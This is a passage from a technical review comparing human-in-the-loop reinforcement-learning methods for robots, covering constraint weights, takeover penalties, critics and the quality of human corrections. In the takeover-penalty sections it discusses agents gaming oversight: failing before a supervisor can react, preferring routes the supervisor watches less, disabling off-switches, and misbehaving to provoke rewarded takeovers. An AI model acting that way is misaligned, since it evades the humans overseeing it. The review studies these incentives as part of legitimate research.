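A small σ means that the human acts consistently, but the action may still be wrong. The supervisor who always brakes at A is consistent, so SiLRI would hold the car close to braking. Suppose the car has also driven alone and the critic has learned that steering earns 0.8. With a constant λ, a large enough gain in value can outweigh the imitation term. SiLRI's multiplier instead keeps rising while the car stays outside the permitted distance, however large the gain. The adaptive weight is therefore more restrictive here than a constant one, although the multiplier's low learning rate delays the effect.

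The opposite error occurs when the human knows two good solutions. A driver might pass the obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, steering by −10 or +10 degrees. The fitted model then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 10 degrees. The large σ relaxes the constraint, so the car gets little help from the driver, even though the driver was right every time. Any remaining pull is toward 0 degrees, which steers the car straight at the obstacle.

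Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that supervisors can't see the robot's whole policy and may correct the robot with a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. They also compared about 40,000 human steps with the actions the fully trained policy would take in the same states. The policy chose different actions, and these had higher values, so even good corrections can become actions the policy should move away from.

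*BEE* measures consistency separately for each part of a movement. It starts from a frozen vision-language-action model that proposes an action, and a small policy learns to adjust the proposal. A correction model learns how the human changes such proposals. For each dimension i of the movement, it predicts a corrected action â_i and a standard deviation σ_i. The policy's action a must satisfy

(1/D) · sum over i of (a_i − â_i)² / σ_i² ≤ 0.3

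where D is the number of dimensions. In the phone-charging task, the spread of the human's corrections differed by a factor of about three between the seven joints of the arm. A deviation of 0.1 adds 4 to the sum for a joint with σ = 0.05, but only 0.44 for a joint with σ = 0.15. The policy therefore has to follow the human closely on the first joint and can adjust the second to suit the critic. As in SiLRI, a learned multiplier for each state enforces the limit.

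*BEE* averaged 91.2% success, compared with 38.8% for the frozen model alone and 42.1% for DSRL, which steers that model without human corrections and had the same total number of robot episodes. The largest gain was in hanging up a snack packet, where the frozen model never succeeded and *BEE* reached 85%. Replacing the separate limits with a single limit per state did not change success at phone charging, where the frozen model already succeeded 90% of the time, but greatly reduced success on the snack task. The single limit put most of the pressure on a joint that the human corrected inconsistently.

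The correction model also needs the robot's proposed action as an input. Without it, the model did worse on the snack task than a version that imitated the raw corrections. This input could also help with the two-solutions problem if the human tends to correct the robot towards whichever side it was already heading for. But *BEE* still fits a single average correction with a spread around it, and treats consistency as evidence of quality. Its estimates of the spread are also less reliable where corrections are rare, as they probably are for unusual failures.

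### Marking out a region instead of a target

*ReF-HIL* doesn't impose a penalty for every departure from the human. It learns a score H(s,a) that is high near actions the human has taken in similar states, and draws a "fence" around the high-scoring region:

H(s,a) ≥ 0.9 · H(s,a_ref)

Here a_ref is the action of a reference policy that learned from successful human experience. Inside the fence, the actor follows the critic with no imitation penalty. Outside it, *ReF-HIL* draws the actor back by replacing the critic's estimate for an action with a value that is lower than a_ref's and falls further with distance.

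A fence can have two separate parts, so in principle it can allow passing an obstacle on the left or the right while excluding steering into it. This works only if the reference policy has chosen a side. If the policy has averaged the two and steers straight ahead, its own action scores low, which lowers the threshold, and the fence then also allows steering into the obstacle.

If the driver always brakes, the imitation term favors braking over both continuing and steering. This helps when the car falsely values continuing at 0.9, because the car can learn to brake without crashing first. But it also makes the car less likely to steer, because the term ranks steering below braking even if the car has already steered round the obstacle and earned 0.8.

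The second part of the method helps the critic early in training. A separate critic learns from successful human experience and from attempts that ended in states the human marked as beyond rescue. A penalty applies if the main critic's value for a_ref is below this separate estimate, but not if it is above. Early in training on a cable-routing task, this cut the critic's average error along one successful attempt from 0.648 to 0.136.

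On five real tasks, *ReF-HIL* reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished between 91.7% and 100%. Removing the value reference lowered success at cable routing from 95% to 46.7%, and removing the fence instead lowered it by 18.3 percentage points. On gear assembly, however, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and cut the time by about half. *ReF-HIL* suggests that the fence can hinder the robot when a task needs only small local adjustments, especially if the corrections are inconsistent.

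The cable-routing task also directly tested imitation inside the fence. One robot trained as usual, and another trained with an added penalty for departing from a_ref, weighted equally with the reinforcement-learning loss. Both needed less and less help at first. After about 70 minutes, the robot without the penalty succeeded 90% of the time, and the robot with it succeeded 45% of the time. Each method was run only once, but the gap is large and agrees with the late decline that Zhao and colleagues saw with a constant weight.

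### A softer comparison by the critic

Mo and colleagues return to the critic in their method, OHP-RL, but replace the on-off switch with a gradual weight. At each takeover step, they compare the human's action with one drawn from the current policy:

target weight = σ( Q(s,a_H) − Q(s,ã) )

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A network learns to reproduce these targets in states where the human took over, and training pushes its output towards 0 in states where the agent acted alone. This output weights a term that pulls the actor towards the human's action and away from the action the human overrode.

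The table compares three ways of using the critic when the human brakes at A and braking has its correct value of 0.5.

| What the critic estimates for the car's own choice | Q-filter | Q-filter with ε = 0.45 | OHP-RL's target weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing, 0 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Steering, 0.8 (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Continuing, 0.9 (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The car should imitate the human in the last case but not in the second. The critic's values can't be used to tell the two apart, because the car's action has the higher value in both, and by a larger margin when the critic is wrong. OHP-RL limits the damage by never closing the gate completely. The reward for success is 1, so values mostly lie between 0 and 1 and the target weight between about 0.27 and 0.73. This also means that an agent that has found something better is still pulled toward the human's action.

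OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. SiLRI reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so OHP-RL was clearly better only at pushing the ball. On the bell task, a fixed weight of 0.5 lowered OHP-RL's success to 76%. Another version kept the gate network but trained it toward a constant target of 0.5 at takeovers, without using the critic. This version still succeeded every time but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4.

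The gate may therefore be useful mainly because it pushes the weight towards 0 where the agent acts alone. If a state appears equally often in both kinds of data, the weight settles at half its target. So the agent imitates less in states it now handles without help, and this doesn't require an accurate critic.

In the sandbag task, Mo and colleagues also had the operator move the robot to a safe area instead of close to the path it should have followed. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. They attribute SiLRI's larger drop to its reliance on cloning the human's actions. If the operator retreated in a similar way each time, those actions would also count as consistent under SiLRI, which would then keep the policy close to movements that don't advance the task.

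### Judging the human's actions after the fact

A critic can also weight recorded actions without comparing them with the agent's untested proposals. AWAC, an older method, imitates every recorded action but gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline. On two easy simulated tasks, where trained policies supplied reliable corrective actions, AWAC learned faster than the other baselines. On a real robot that had to pick up a spoon, it started well and then became unstable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made its advantage estimates inaccurate, which led it to reinforce bad grasps.

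*ROVE* reduces this risk by training the critic before each policy update. The critic is first pretrained on a large collection of robot and human demonstrations. In each round, *ROVE* then collects a batch of attempts by a humanoid robot, trains the critic on them, labels the actions, and retrains the policy. The drawback is that the policy improves in rounds rather than continuously.

The method divides each episode with a takeover into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation to the robot's pose, and the recovery. The failure penalty from the previous section comes at the end of the adaptation stage, so neither the robot's attempt nor the operator's hesitant first movements get credit for the recovery. The penalty is 500, compared with 1 for each ordinary step. Placing it at the start of the takeover instead lowered success at erasing a whiteboard from 65% to 50%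 in the version with longer value targets, again a difference of only three trials.

*ROVE*'s critic estimates the value of a state instead of an action, so it can learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. An ordinary average over good and bad attempts would set a low standard, so the training loss weights squared errors by 0.7 when the target is above the estimate and by 0.3 when it is below. This raises the estimate towards the better outcomes. If half the records at A show braking and half show steering, the average is 0.65, but this loss gives A a value of 0.71. Steering then has an advantage of +0.09 and braking one of −0.21.

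Actions in the top 30% by advantage receive a positive label, whether they came from the human or the robot. The policy learns from all the actions with their labels, as in RECAP. When it runs, it makes a prediction for each label and moves from the negative prediction towards the positive one. Over three rounds of 70 to 100 new episodes each, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster.

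Because the same loss leans towards better outcomes, it overestimates values when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a grasp works half the time by chance and is worth 1 when it does and 0 otherwise. The loss gives the state before the grasp a value of 0.7 instead of 0.5. If every record from A shows braking, the value of A is 0.5 and braking has an advantage of 0, so *ROVE* can't favor a better action until the robot, or a more inventive operator, steers.

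## Changing the reward around a takeover

The methods described so far learn from what the human does after taking control. The takeover itself is also informative, because a supervisor who steps in has usually seen something go wrong. Several methods turn the takeover into a reward or use it to adjust the value estimates around it. Most of them still train on every transition with the same reinforcement-learning update.

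### RLIF: a penalty for needing help

In RLIF, Luo and colleagues do away with the task reward altogether. The agent receives

r = −1 on the pre-takeover step, and r = 0 on every other step

RLPD, an ordinary off-policy algorithm, then trains the agent on all the transitions. The best possible return is 0, which the agent gets by finishing an episode without a takeover. The human's actions stay in the buffer as experience, but the agent gets no reward for copying them.

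In the driving example, the step (P, fast) now earns −1 and every other step earns 0. The car learns to drive slowly at P, so it avoids the emergency instead of learning to brake in it. It doesn't matter that the human brakes when steering would have been better.

But the car also gives up its best option. Driving fast and then steering earns 0.72 under the task reward, while driving slowly earns 0.3. The human took over because the car was about to continue at A, but the car never carried out that action, so the penalty falls on the decision before it. Penalizing the earlier step matters less on a robot that acts ten times a second, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, because consecutive steps are so similar.

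### What RLIF assumes about timing

Luo and colleagues model the human as two separate things: a policy for acting, π_exp, and a value function for judging the agent, Q_ref, which belongs to a reference policy π_ref. The human may be a much better judge than driver. The probability of a takeover in state s is

β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here δ is how much worse the agent's action has to look before the human reacts, and β is close to 1, for example 0.95. The human usually steps in when the agent's action is clearly worse than the human's own, but occasionally fails to step in or does so unnecessarily.

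Under this kind of model, Luo and colleagues bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Write V*, V_ref and V_exp for the expected returns of the best policy, the reference policy and the human's policy under the true task reward:

RLIF: shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: shortfall ≤ (V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

The last term allows for errors too small to provoke a takeover. For DAgger, ε is the share of visited states in which the learned policy departs from the human's policy. For RLIF, that share is calculated separately for the human's policy and the reference policy, and ε is the larger of the two. DAgger's bound depends on how well the human acts, while RLIF's depends on how well the human acts or judges, whichever is better. Luo and colleagues give a one-state example in which both bounds hold exactly.

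The result is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the judge would not interrupt the human's own policy. In the proof, this means that none of the human's actions is more than δ worse than the reference policy's, so the two policies' returns can differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). Suppose γ = 0.99, the reference policy falls 0.1 short of the best return, and the human falls 0.6 short. Then δ must be at least 0.005, which makes the last term at least 0.5ε. If the learned policy differs from the others almost everywhere, RLIF's bound is about 0.6, no better than the human's own shortfall. The theory supports the idea that good judgement can make up for poor control, but experiments have to measure the size of the benefit.

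### Results with weaker experts

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation, using trained policies of varying skill in place of the human. The table shows scores for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Skill of the simulated human | RLIF, takeovers timed by a good judge | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
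| About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |

RLIF did almost as well with the weakest expert as with the strongest when takeovers were well timed, but it only reached the weakest expert's level when they were random. HG-DAgger scored low partly because it had few corrections to copy. When the expert took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.7 with the strongest expert but 19.7 with the weakest, so more data raised it only to the expert's level.

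A second experiment kept the weakest expert and made the judge worse. RLIF's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8 with a mediocre judge and to 33.6 with a poor one. With the poor judge and the strongest expert, the average score was 78.9, although the runs varied widely. The expert's skill therefore matters again when takeovers are badly timed.

RLIF's buffer also started with ten recordings of expert walking, all labelled 0, the highest reward available. Cloning just those recordings scored 44.5, so the agent did not learn to walk solely from a 20% expert's takeovers and their timing. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, RLIF started with fifty expert recordings and reached 75.1 even when a 15% expert took over at random. The initial recordings may explain much of that score.

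With a real operator and five imperfect demonstrations, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success. Reward functions for cloth are hard to write, so this task suits a method that doesn't need one.

RLIF thus assumes that the human intervenes at the right moments, rather than that the human acts well. This suits a supervisor who understands the task but controls the robot clumsily, far more than an inattentive expert.

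### Avoiding takeovers without behaving better

An agent trained on RLIF's reward learns to prevent takeovers, which it can do by behaving well or by failing too quickly for the human to react. Driving fast brings a penalty of 1 if the car reaches A and the supervisor steps in, but no penalty if the supervisor is looking away and the car crashes. Suppose two roads are equally dangerous, but the supervisor catches 90% of the car's errors on one and 20% on the other. The average penalty per error is 0.9 on the first road and 0.2 on the second, so the car learns to prefer the second road, where it crashes more often.

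An agent can also gain by delaying the penalty. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives after 100 steps is discounted to about 37% of its value, and finishing the task earns no more than doing nothing. Idling avoids the penalty only if the supervisor tolerates it. Teegavarapu and colleagues observed that participants tended to take over when progress stalled, which would penalise an idle robot too.

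These are inferences from the reward rule. Luo and colleagues' robots did learn their tasks, and in a simulated pen-turning task takeovers became rarer as success rose. In the off-switch tests described earlier, agents that counted interruptions as part of the task learned to disable them, which is direct evidence of avoidance. A takeover penalty creates that incentive on purpose, so a system trained with one should not have access to anything that blocks the human's controls or view.

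Keeping the task reward removes the benefit of doing nothing, and adding a penalty for failure means that an unnoticed crash still lowers the agent's return. *Res-HIL* does both. It also spreads the takeover penalty over the agent's last three steps. The final step gets the largest share because earlier steps are less certain to have contributed to the problem. In the driving example, some of the penalty would fall on decisions made before P.

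*Res-HIL* applies this penalty only to the first few takeovers in each episode. Otherwise, an attempt that needed many corrections could have a negative return even if it eventually succeeded. The drawback is that the agent is not penalized for any further takeovers in that episode.

### GAINS: when the timing is inconsistent

People don't always step in at the same point, even when they watch the same failure twice. Zhang and colleagues designed GAINS for this problem. Their reward is +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover or for a safety violation. On real robots, every other step receives −0.05. In simulation, a detected crash therefore receives the same penalty as a takeover, which removes the advantage of failing before the human reacts.

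The same action in the same state can now lead to different returns, because the human may step in at once, a second later or not at all, and the attempt may succeed or fail. An ordinary critic learns only the average return. GAINS uses a distributional critic, which estimates a set of quantiles of the return. The 0.2 quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below 20% of the time.

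To form a target, GAINS collects the quantile estimates of several critics for the next state and action, sorts them and discards the highest ones. The rest become

y_j = r + γ ẑ_j

where ẑ_j is the j-th remaining estimate. Discarding the top of the range counteracts overestimation, which Zhang and colleagues saw in real training when robots kept returning to bad states despite repeated corrections.

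GAINS also changes how the critic's loss treats large errors. A common choice is to square errors up to 1 and let the loss grow linearly beyond that. With a success reward of 10, this would weaken the response to a rare success, so GAINS squares errors up to 10.

The distribution also affects how the robot acts during training. The robot samples several actions from its policy, scores each by the average of its lower quantiles, and carries out the one with the highest score. Suppose a risky action leads to a return of 9 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, while a safer action always leads to 6.8. The risky action has the higher average, 7.0. But if the score averages only the lowest 70% of outcomes, the risky action scores about 6.1 and the safer one still scores 6.8, so the robot chooses the safer one.

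Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks, where people chose when to intervene and trained policies supplied the corrective actions. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at pushing three boxes into place, which they report as an improvement of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. When they disturbed the robots after training, GAINS recovered 80.3% of the time on average over the four tasks. On real robots, it reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. RLIF did poorly with the plug, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to late or inaccurate takeovers when the operator's view was blocked.

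It is less clear that handling inconsistent timing explains these improvements. On the box task, choosing actions without the pessimistic score lowered success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. An ordinary critic also did clearly worse. But returning to the usual error threshold lowered success by 30.7%, and that threshold concerns the size of the success reward, not the timing of takeovers. None of these tests varied how consistent the humans were. GAINS had its clearest lead on the box task and on straightening a rope. The corrective policies for both tasks had been trained with GAINS, though every method received the same kind of help.

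The penalty also only partly discourages the agent from relying on rescue. Without discounting, an episode with one takeover that ends in success has a return of 9, far more than a failure. If the critic credits the agent's earlier steps with that success, a penalty of 1 removes only a small part of the unearned credit.

### PACT: a penalty that depends on the critic

A fixed penalty applies equally to every takeover, including those that come too early or for no good reason. In PACT, described earlier, Liu and colleagues leave the reward unchanged. They lower the critic's targets on stretches where the robot seems to have moved further from completing the task, and only if the critic assigns a higher value to the agent's action than to the human's at the takeover.

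PACT finds these stretches with its progress network, which is trained to predict t/T at step t of a demonstration with T steps. A bad stretch begins where the prediction drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, and ends when the prediction starts to rise steadily again or the human takes over.

Liu and colleagues checked the result against the arm's movements. On a block-insertion task, the arm's path was less direct in the marked stretches, and its direction differed from the nearest demonstration by 67 degrees on average, compared with 42 degrees elsewhere. This suggests the network does pick out worse movement. But because it detects drops, it can miss a robot that is merely stuck, which is a common reason for people to take over. Liu and colleagues add that it can go wrong on tasks with repetitive movements or where progress doesn't rise steadily.

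With the correction, PACT's critic underestimated the recorded returns in the marked stretches, whereas HIL-SERL's had overestimated them. The underestimate averaged 0.042 to 0.152, depending on the task. These lower values aren't necessarily wrong, because the recorded returns include the human's rescue. Nobody measured what the robot would have earned alone, so it isn't known whether PACT's values are more accurate than HIL-SERL's.

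PACT gives the agent less reason to avoid takeovers than RLIF does, because its correction disappears once the critic ranks the human's action above the agent's, and the task reward still defines success. PACT relies on the human in a different way, by assuming that the human's action at the start of the takeover is better than the agent's. If an operator hesitates or makes a poor first move, and the critic correctly ranks the agent's action higher, PACT still lowers the values of earlier steps.

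### MILE: learning when the human does nothing

If a supervisor watches and does not intervene, the agent's behaviour was probably acceptable. RLIF uses this only by not penalising those steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* uses it directly as training data. The method has no reward or critic, and it trains a policy to predict both when the human takes over and what the human does.

The human in their model has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so relies on an expectation of what the robot will do. For a human who would take action a_H, the probability of a takeover is

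Φ( Q(s,a_H) − average Q(s,a′) over the robot's expected actions − c )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. Suppose c = 0.5 and the supervisor at A would brake, which is worth 0.5. If the supervisor expects the car to continue (worth 0), the probability of a takeover is Φ(0) = 50%. If the supervisor expects it to steer (worth 0.8), the probability is Φ(−0.8), or about 21%.

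The robot doesn't know these values. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore assume that the human picks each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). The difference between two actions' values then equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so the policy network can stand in for Q. A second network learns what the human expects from the robot. The loss is

½ · (error in predicting whether the human takes over) + ½ · (−log π(a_H|s) on takeover steps)

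The second part is behaviour cloning. The first part also uses steps without a takeover. If the model predicts a takeover but none occurs, training reduces the gap in log-probability between the policy's preferred actions and those the human expected from the robot. This moves the policy closer to behaviour the human was willing to let continue.

MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes on a real robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole, while the other imitation methods barely improved. In simulation, it matched or beat every other method tested, including RLIF, when each had the same small number of interventions. Those simulations favour MILE because the simulated human decided when to intervene using MILE's own formula. A study with ten people is better evidence for the formula, which predicted their takeovers more accurately than both a rule that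 always predicted no takeover and a network trained directly on earlier takeovers.

MILE has no return to maximise, so its policy can't gain by preventing or provoking takeovers. But it relies on stronger assumptions about the human, who has to choose good actions most of the time and know roughly what the robot will do. The formula also depends only on the current state, whereas the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study responded to progress over several steps.

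### When a reward for human steps backfires

A system can reward the human's correction instead of penalising the agent's mistake. In a preliminary experiment for *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried the simplest version, a reward of +1 for every human transition. The agent failed to learn the task no matter how much help it had. It learned to misbehave constantly, because that made the human take over and so earned the reward.

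This is direct evidence that a reward for human steps can teach an agent to provoke takeovers, although the paper gives no figures for it. The bonus also couldn't be balanced with a reward of −1 for the action the human overrode, because that action has no recorded outcome.

Their own method, proxy value propagation, gets round this by setting values instead of rewards. At each takeover step, it trains the critic to give the human's action a_H a value of +1 and the agent's rejected action a_N a value of −1:

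label loss = [Q(s,a_H) − 1]² + [Q(s,a_N) + 1]²

No outcome is needed for these labels. A second loss, on all transitions, passes the values back to earlier steps without any reward:

propagation loss = [Q(s,a) − γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]²

Multiplying out the label loss gives 2[Q(s,a_N) − Q(s,a_H)] plus the squares of the two values and a constant. The difference pushes the values of the two actions apart, and the squares stop those values from growing without limit. In a driving simulator, replacing the label loss with the difference alone cut the success rate from 73% to 27%.

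In another simulator with heavy traffic, the method reached 86% success after 40,000 steps, of which a human controlled 14,600. HG-DAgger reached 5%, and a weighted form of imitation reached 47%. Without the propagation loss, the method's success fell to 22%, so most of the benefit came from spreading the labels to other states. Peng and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint and repeated some of the human experiments only a few times or not at all.

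Adding the simulator's own reward lowered success to 76%. Peng and colleagues suggest that this reward doesn't match what people want. The scales may also conflict, because an episode's total reward in that simulator is in the hundreds, while the labels keep the values of the human's actions near 1.

This method is closer to a hybrid loss than to RLIF. In the driving example, braking gets the highest label regardless of its reward, so the car doesn't learn to prefer steering. The label also propagates to the step before the takeover, where the target for driving fast becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while driving slowly ends the episode and gets 0. The car therefore learns to drive into the emergency and brake there. This isn't quite the same as learning to provoke a takeover, since the label rewards braking even if the car brakes by itself, but it still raises the value of the situation before the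 takeover. Peng and colleagues state that they assume the human always acts as desired, and that poor human behaviour damages learning.

### Q-OIL: keeping a bonus from flowing back

Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted the agent to explore where the human had guided it, without treating the human's actions as correct. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus b to the reward on human transitions and trains two critics:

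task target = r + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

optimistic target = r + b · I + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

In both, a′ comes from the current policy. The actor learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. That critic's target includes the bonus for the current step only, because the task critic supplies the value of all later steps.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the car has learned to brake at A. The optimistic critic assigns braking a value of 0.6, and the task critic assigns it 0.5. The target for driving fast is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in both critics. With a single critic, the target would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If driving slowly were worth 0.5, a car trained with the single critic would therefore drive fast into danger, while one trained with Q-OIL would drive slowly.

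The difference is much larger for a long takeover. Q-OIL's usual settings are b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 for success. If a single critic accumulated the bonus over a takeover of 50 steps, the bonuses would add up to about 0.99, almost as much as success. A takeover that never ended would be worth 2.5, so an agent could do better by needing help forever than by completing the task. With two critics, the bonus adds only 0.025 to any step.

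Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a 20 × 20 grid, where an agent had to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal while an imperfect expert sometimes took over. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck. When they used two critics, values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it.

They then varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks, with a simulated human who intervened when progress stalled. Q-OIL's success rate was stable across this range, but with a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew, and training failed at the highest values. Both experiments show that letting the bonus flow back harms learning. They don't show that the robots deliberately sought takeovers, which would require measuring whether the agent made more errors when a human was ready to help.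 The evidence for that is still Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment.

Even with separate critics, some of the bonus can reach agent steps that resemble human ones, because a neural network gives similar values to similar inputs. Teegavarapu and colleagues consider this useful because it extends exploration beyond the exact states where the human acted. It could also raise the values of the agent's last steps before a takeover if they closely resemble the human's first ones.

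They argue that the bonus fades by itself, because human transitions make up less of the buffer as the agent needs less help. This is true of the average over the buffer but not necessarily of a particular action. If the human braked at A and the agent now steers there, every record of braking keeps the bonus, and the optimistic critic's value for braking remains 0.5 + b. The car still steers as long as b is less than 0.3, the true difference between the two actions. A bonus of 0.5 would therefore make the car brake, while a bonus of 0.025 can change the agent's final choice only where the human's action is nearly as good as the best one.

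Q-OIL also includes the small, fixed cloning term mentioned earlier, which is meant to guide the agent better than random exploration early in training. Q-OIL therefore uses a hybrid loss as well as a changed reward. Unlike the bonus, the cloning term pulls the agent towards a poor action regardless of how that action's value compares with the alternatives.

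## How good human corrections are, and what happens when they get worse

A robot's final success rate depends on both its supervisor's corrections and the learning method, so researchers have to measure the quality of the corrections separately. Only a few projects have done this.

### Scoring a takeover in steps to the goal

The most detailed measurements come from the study of eight supervisors by Teegavarapu and colleagues, described earlier. All eight had experience controlling robots remotely, and the simulated arm learned with HIL-SERL's method in all 24 runs. To score the supervisors' actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task with RLPD and treated its value estimates as correct.

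The only reward comes at the end of a task, so an action that leads to the goal in n steps is worth about γⁿ. The researchers can therefore convert an action's value back into a number of steps. The score compares this number for the chosen action a with the number for the reference policy's action a*:

score = n(s,a) / n(s,a*)

A perfect action scores 1. If the robot could have finished in 20 steps but needs 30 after the human's action, the score is 1.5. Takeover actions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for actions from full demonstrations.

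The difference between these averages is more informative than their size. If a gripper is ten steps from its goal, wasting one step gives a score of 1.1, and moving one step the wrong way gives 1.2. Even one step from the goal, a wasted step scores only 2, so slowness can't explain an average above 3. Either some actions did damage that takes many steps to repair, such as dropping an object, or the reference values are wrong. The conversion also counts risk as steps, so with γ = 0.99, a drop in the chance of success from 100% to 90% is equivalent to about ten extra steps.

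Two things could exaggerate the gap between takeovers and demonstrations. Takeovers begin in awkward states caused by the robot's errors, where an equally skilled person may do worse. The reference critic may also have been trained on little data from such states and underestimate the value of what people do there.

A second score measures whole takeovers by dividing the reduction in steps to the goal by the takeover's length. A ten-step takeover that begins 30 steps from the goal scores 0.6 if it ends 24 steps away and −0.5 if it ends 35 steps away. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that 83.0% of takeovers scored below 1, the pace of near-expert progress, and 30.1% scored below 0, meaning they ended farther from the goal than they began. If the reference values were exact, no takeover could score above 1, so the other 17% either were flawless or, more likely, had scores inflated by errors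 in those values.

The researchers also compared each human action with the robot's action in the same state. The human's action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. For the least successful participant, the robot's action was at least as good almost half the time. Random errors in the reference values would push these shares towards 50%, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

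The takeovers can still be useful. People mostly took over when progress stalled, and a takeover can free a stuck robot even if many of its individual actions are no better than the robot's. But an imitation term copies individual actions, and by this measure, between 30% and 48% of them are no better than the ones they replaced.

### Where people's actions vary

Zhao and colleagues measured the consistency of human actions instead of their value. They fitted a normal distribution to the actions in 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, to estimate how much the actions varied during the task. The actions were similar while people picked up the knot and varied most in states that needed precision. Based on this observation, SiLRI imitates the human less where their actions vary more.

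The variation may also arise because the knot is soft and hangs differently each time, which may change the right movement near the hook. A model that misses those differences will make a careful operator look inconsistent. The measurements come from full demonstrations, and people may vary more, or in other places, when they take over from a robot in trouble.

How consistent people appear also depends on whether the model receives the robot's proposed action as an input. Suppose a driver always steers by 10 degrees while the car proposes anything from 0 to 6. Measured as changes to the proposal, the driver's corrections range from 4 to 10 degrees. *BEE* describes this problem in a version of its correction model that did not receive the proposal, so its estimates partly reflected how much the robot varied. When the model did receive the proposal, its prediction was closer to the human's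 action than the proposal was, in all seven joints of the arm.

### What the controls allow

Some poor corrections have little to do with the operator's judgement. Operators of the humanoid in *ROVE* feel neither force nor touch, the system translates their movements to the robot imperfectly, and the robot's joints have limits that a human body lacks. Before each takeover, an operator tries to match the robot's pose while looking through a headset. These difficulties help explain why even highly skilled operators hesitate at first.

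Controls can also make a competent person consistently slow. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations on a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time, so operators had to break sensible movements into separate pieces. A policy cloned from these demonstrations moved the same way and took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object.

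Their own method needed 12 seconds, or 11 according to the conference version by Li, Jain and colleagues (2026). It ignores the demonstrated actions and learns only how close each state is to the goal, then rewards the robot for getting closer. For states nobody demonstrated, it estimates that closeness by interpolating between earlier and later states on the robot's path where its estimates are reliable. In a small grid world, the demonstrators could move only horizontally and vertically, while the agent could also move diagonally. Of the methods tested, only this one found the diagonal shortcut.

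Li and colleagues also varied the limit on the demonstrator's movements in a simulated pushing task, allowing either 70% or 5% of the robot's range of movement per step. Cloning got much worse under the tighter limit, while their method remained efficient. These experiments show that people can provide good information about where to go even when their actions are poor, but they don't test a uniform update because they use full demonstrations and no task reward.

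A uniform update can correct for slowness through discounting, but the signal is weak. If the goal is ten full-speed steps away and the human moves at a tenth of that speed, then with γ = 0.99 one slow step is worth only about 0.9% less than a fast one. The critic must be accurate to within 1% to tell them apart. Robots can still exploit such differences. Zhao and colleagues found that HG-DAgger, which only imitates, took about 20 steps longer than SiLRI to open a cabinet and about 25 steps longer to close a bin. SiLRI also became faster than the human operators at closing the bin and inserting a USB plug.

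### When people step in

To test how consistently people time takeovers, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of robot failures from 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings. For the second operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds).

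A robot that acts ten times a second takes about three steps in a third of a second and 33 in 3.3 seconds. A method such as RLIF, which penalises the last step before a takeover, could therefore penalise very different actions after the same failure.

The test measures consistency, not whether people step in too late, because the videos have no correct moment to compare with. Unlike live supervisors, the operators knew how each video ended after the first viewing, which could have led them to step in earlier. They also had no robot to protect, so they had less reason to pay attention.

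### What each fault would teach the robot

Random error in the corrections harms a cloning term less than other faults do. Suppose a driver means to steer by 10 degrees at A, but the actual angle varies with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Cloning with a squared penalty learns the average angle, which is typically off by 2 degrees after four corrections and by 0.4 degrees after 100. A margin term works less well, because it can't rank each of several different actions above all the others. With a uniform update, the variation can even help, because the critic is trained on what happens after steering by 6, 10 and 14 degrees.

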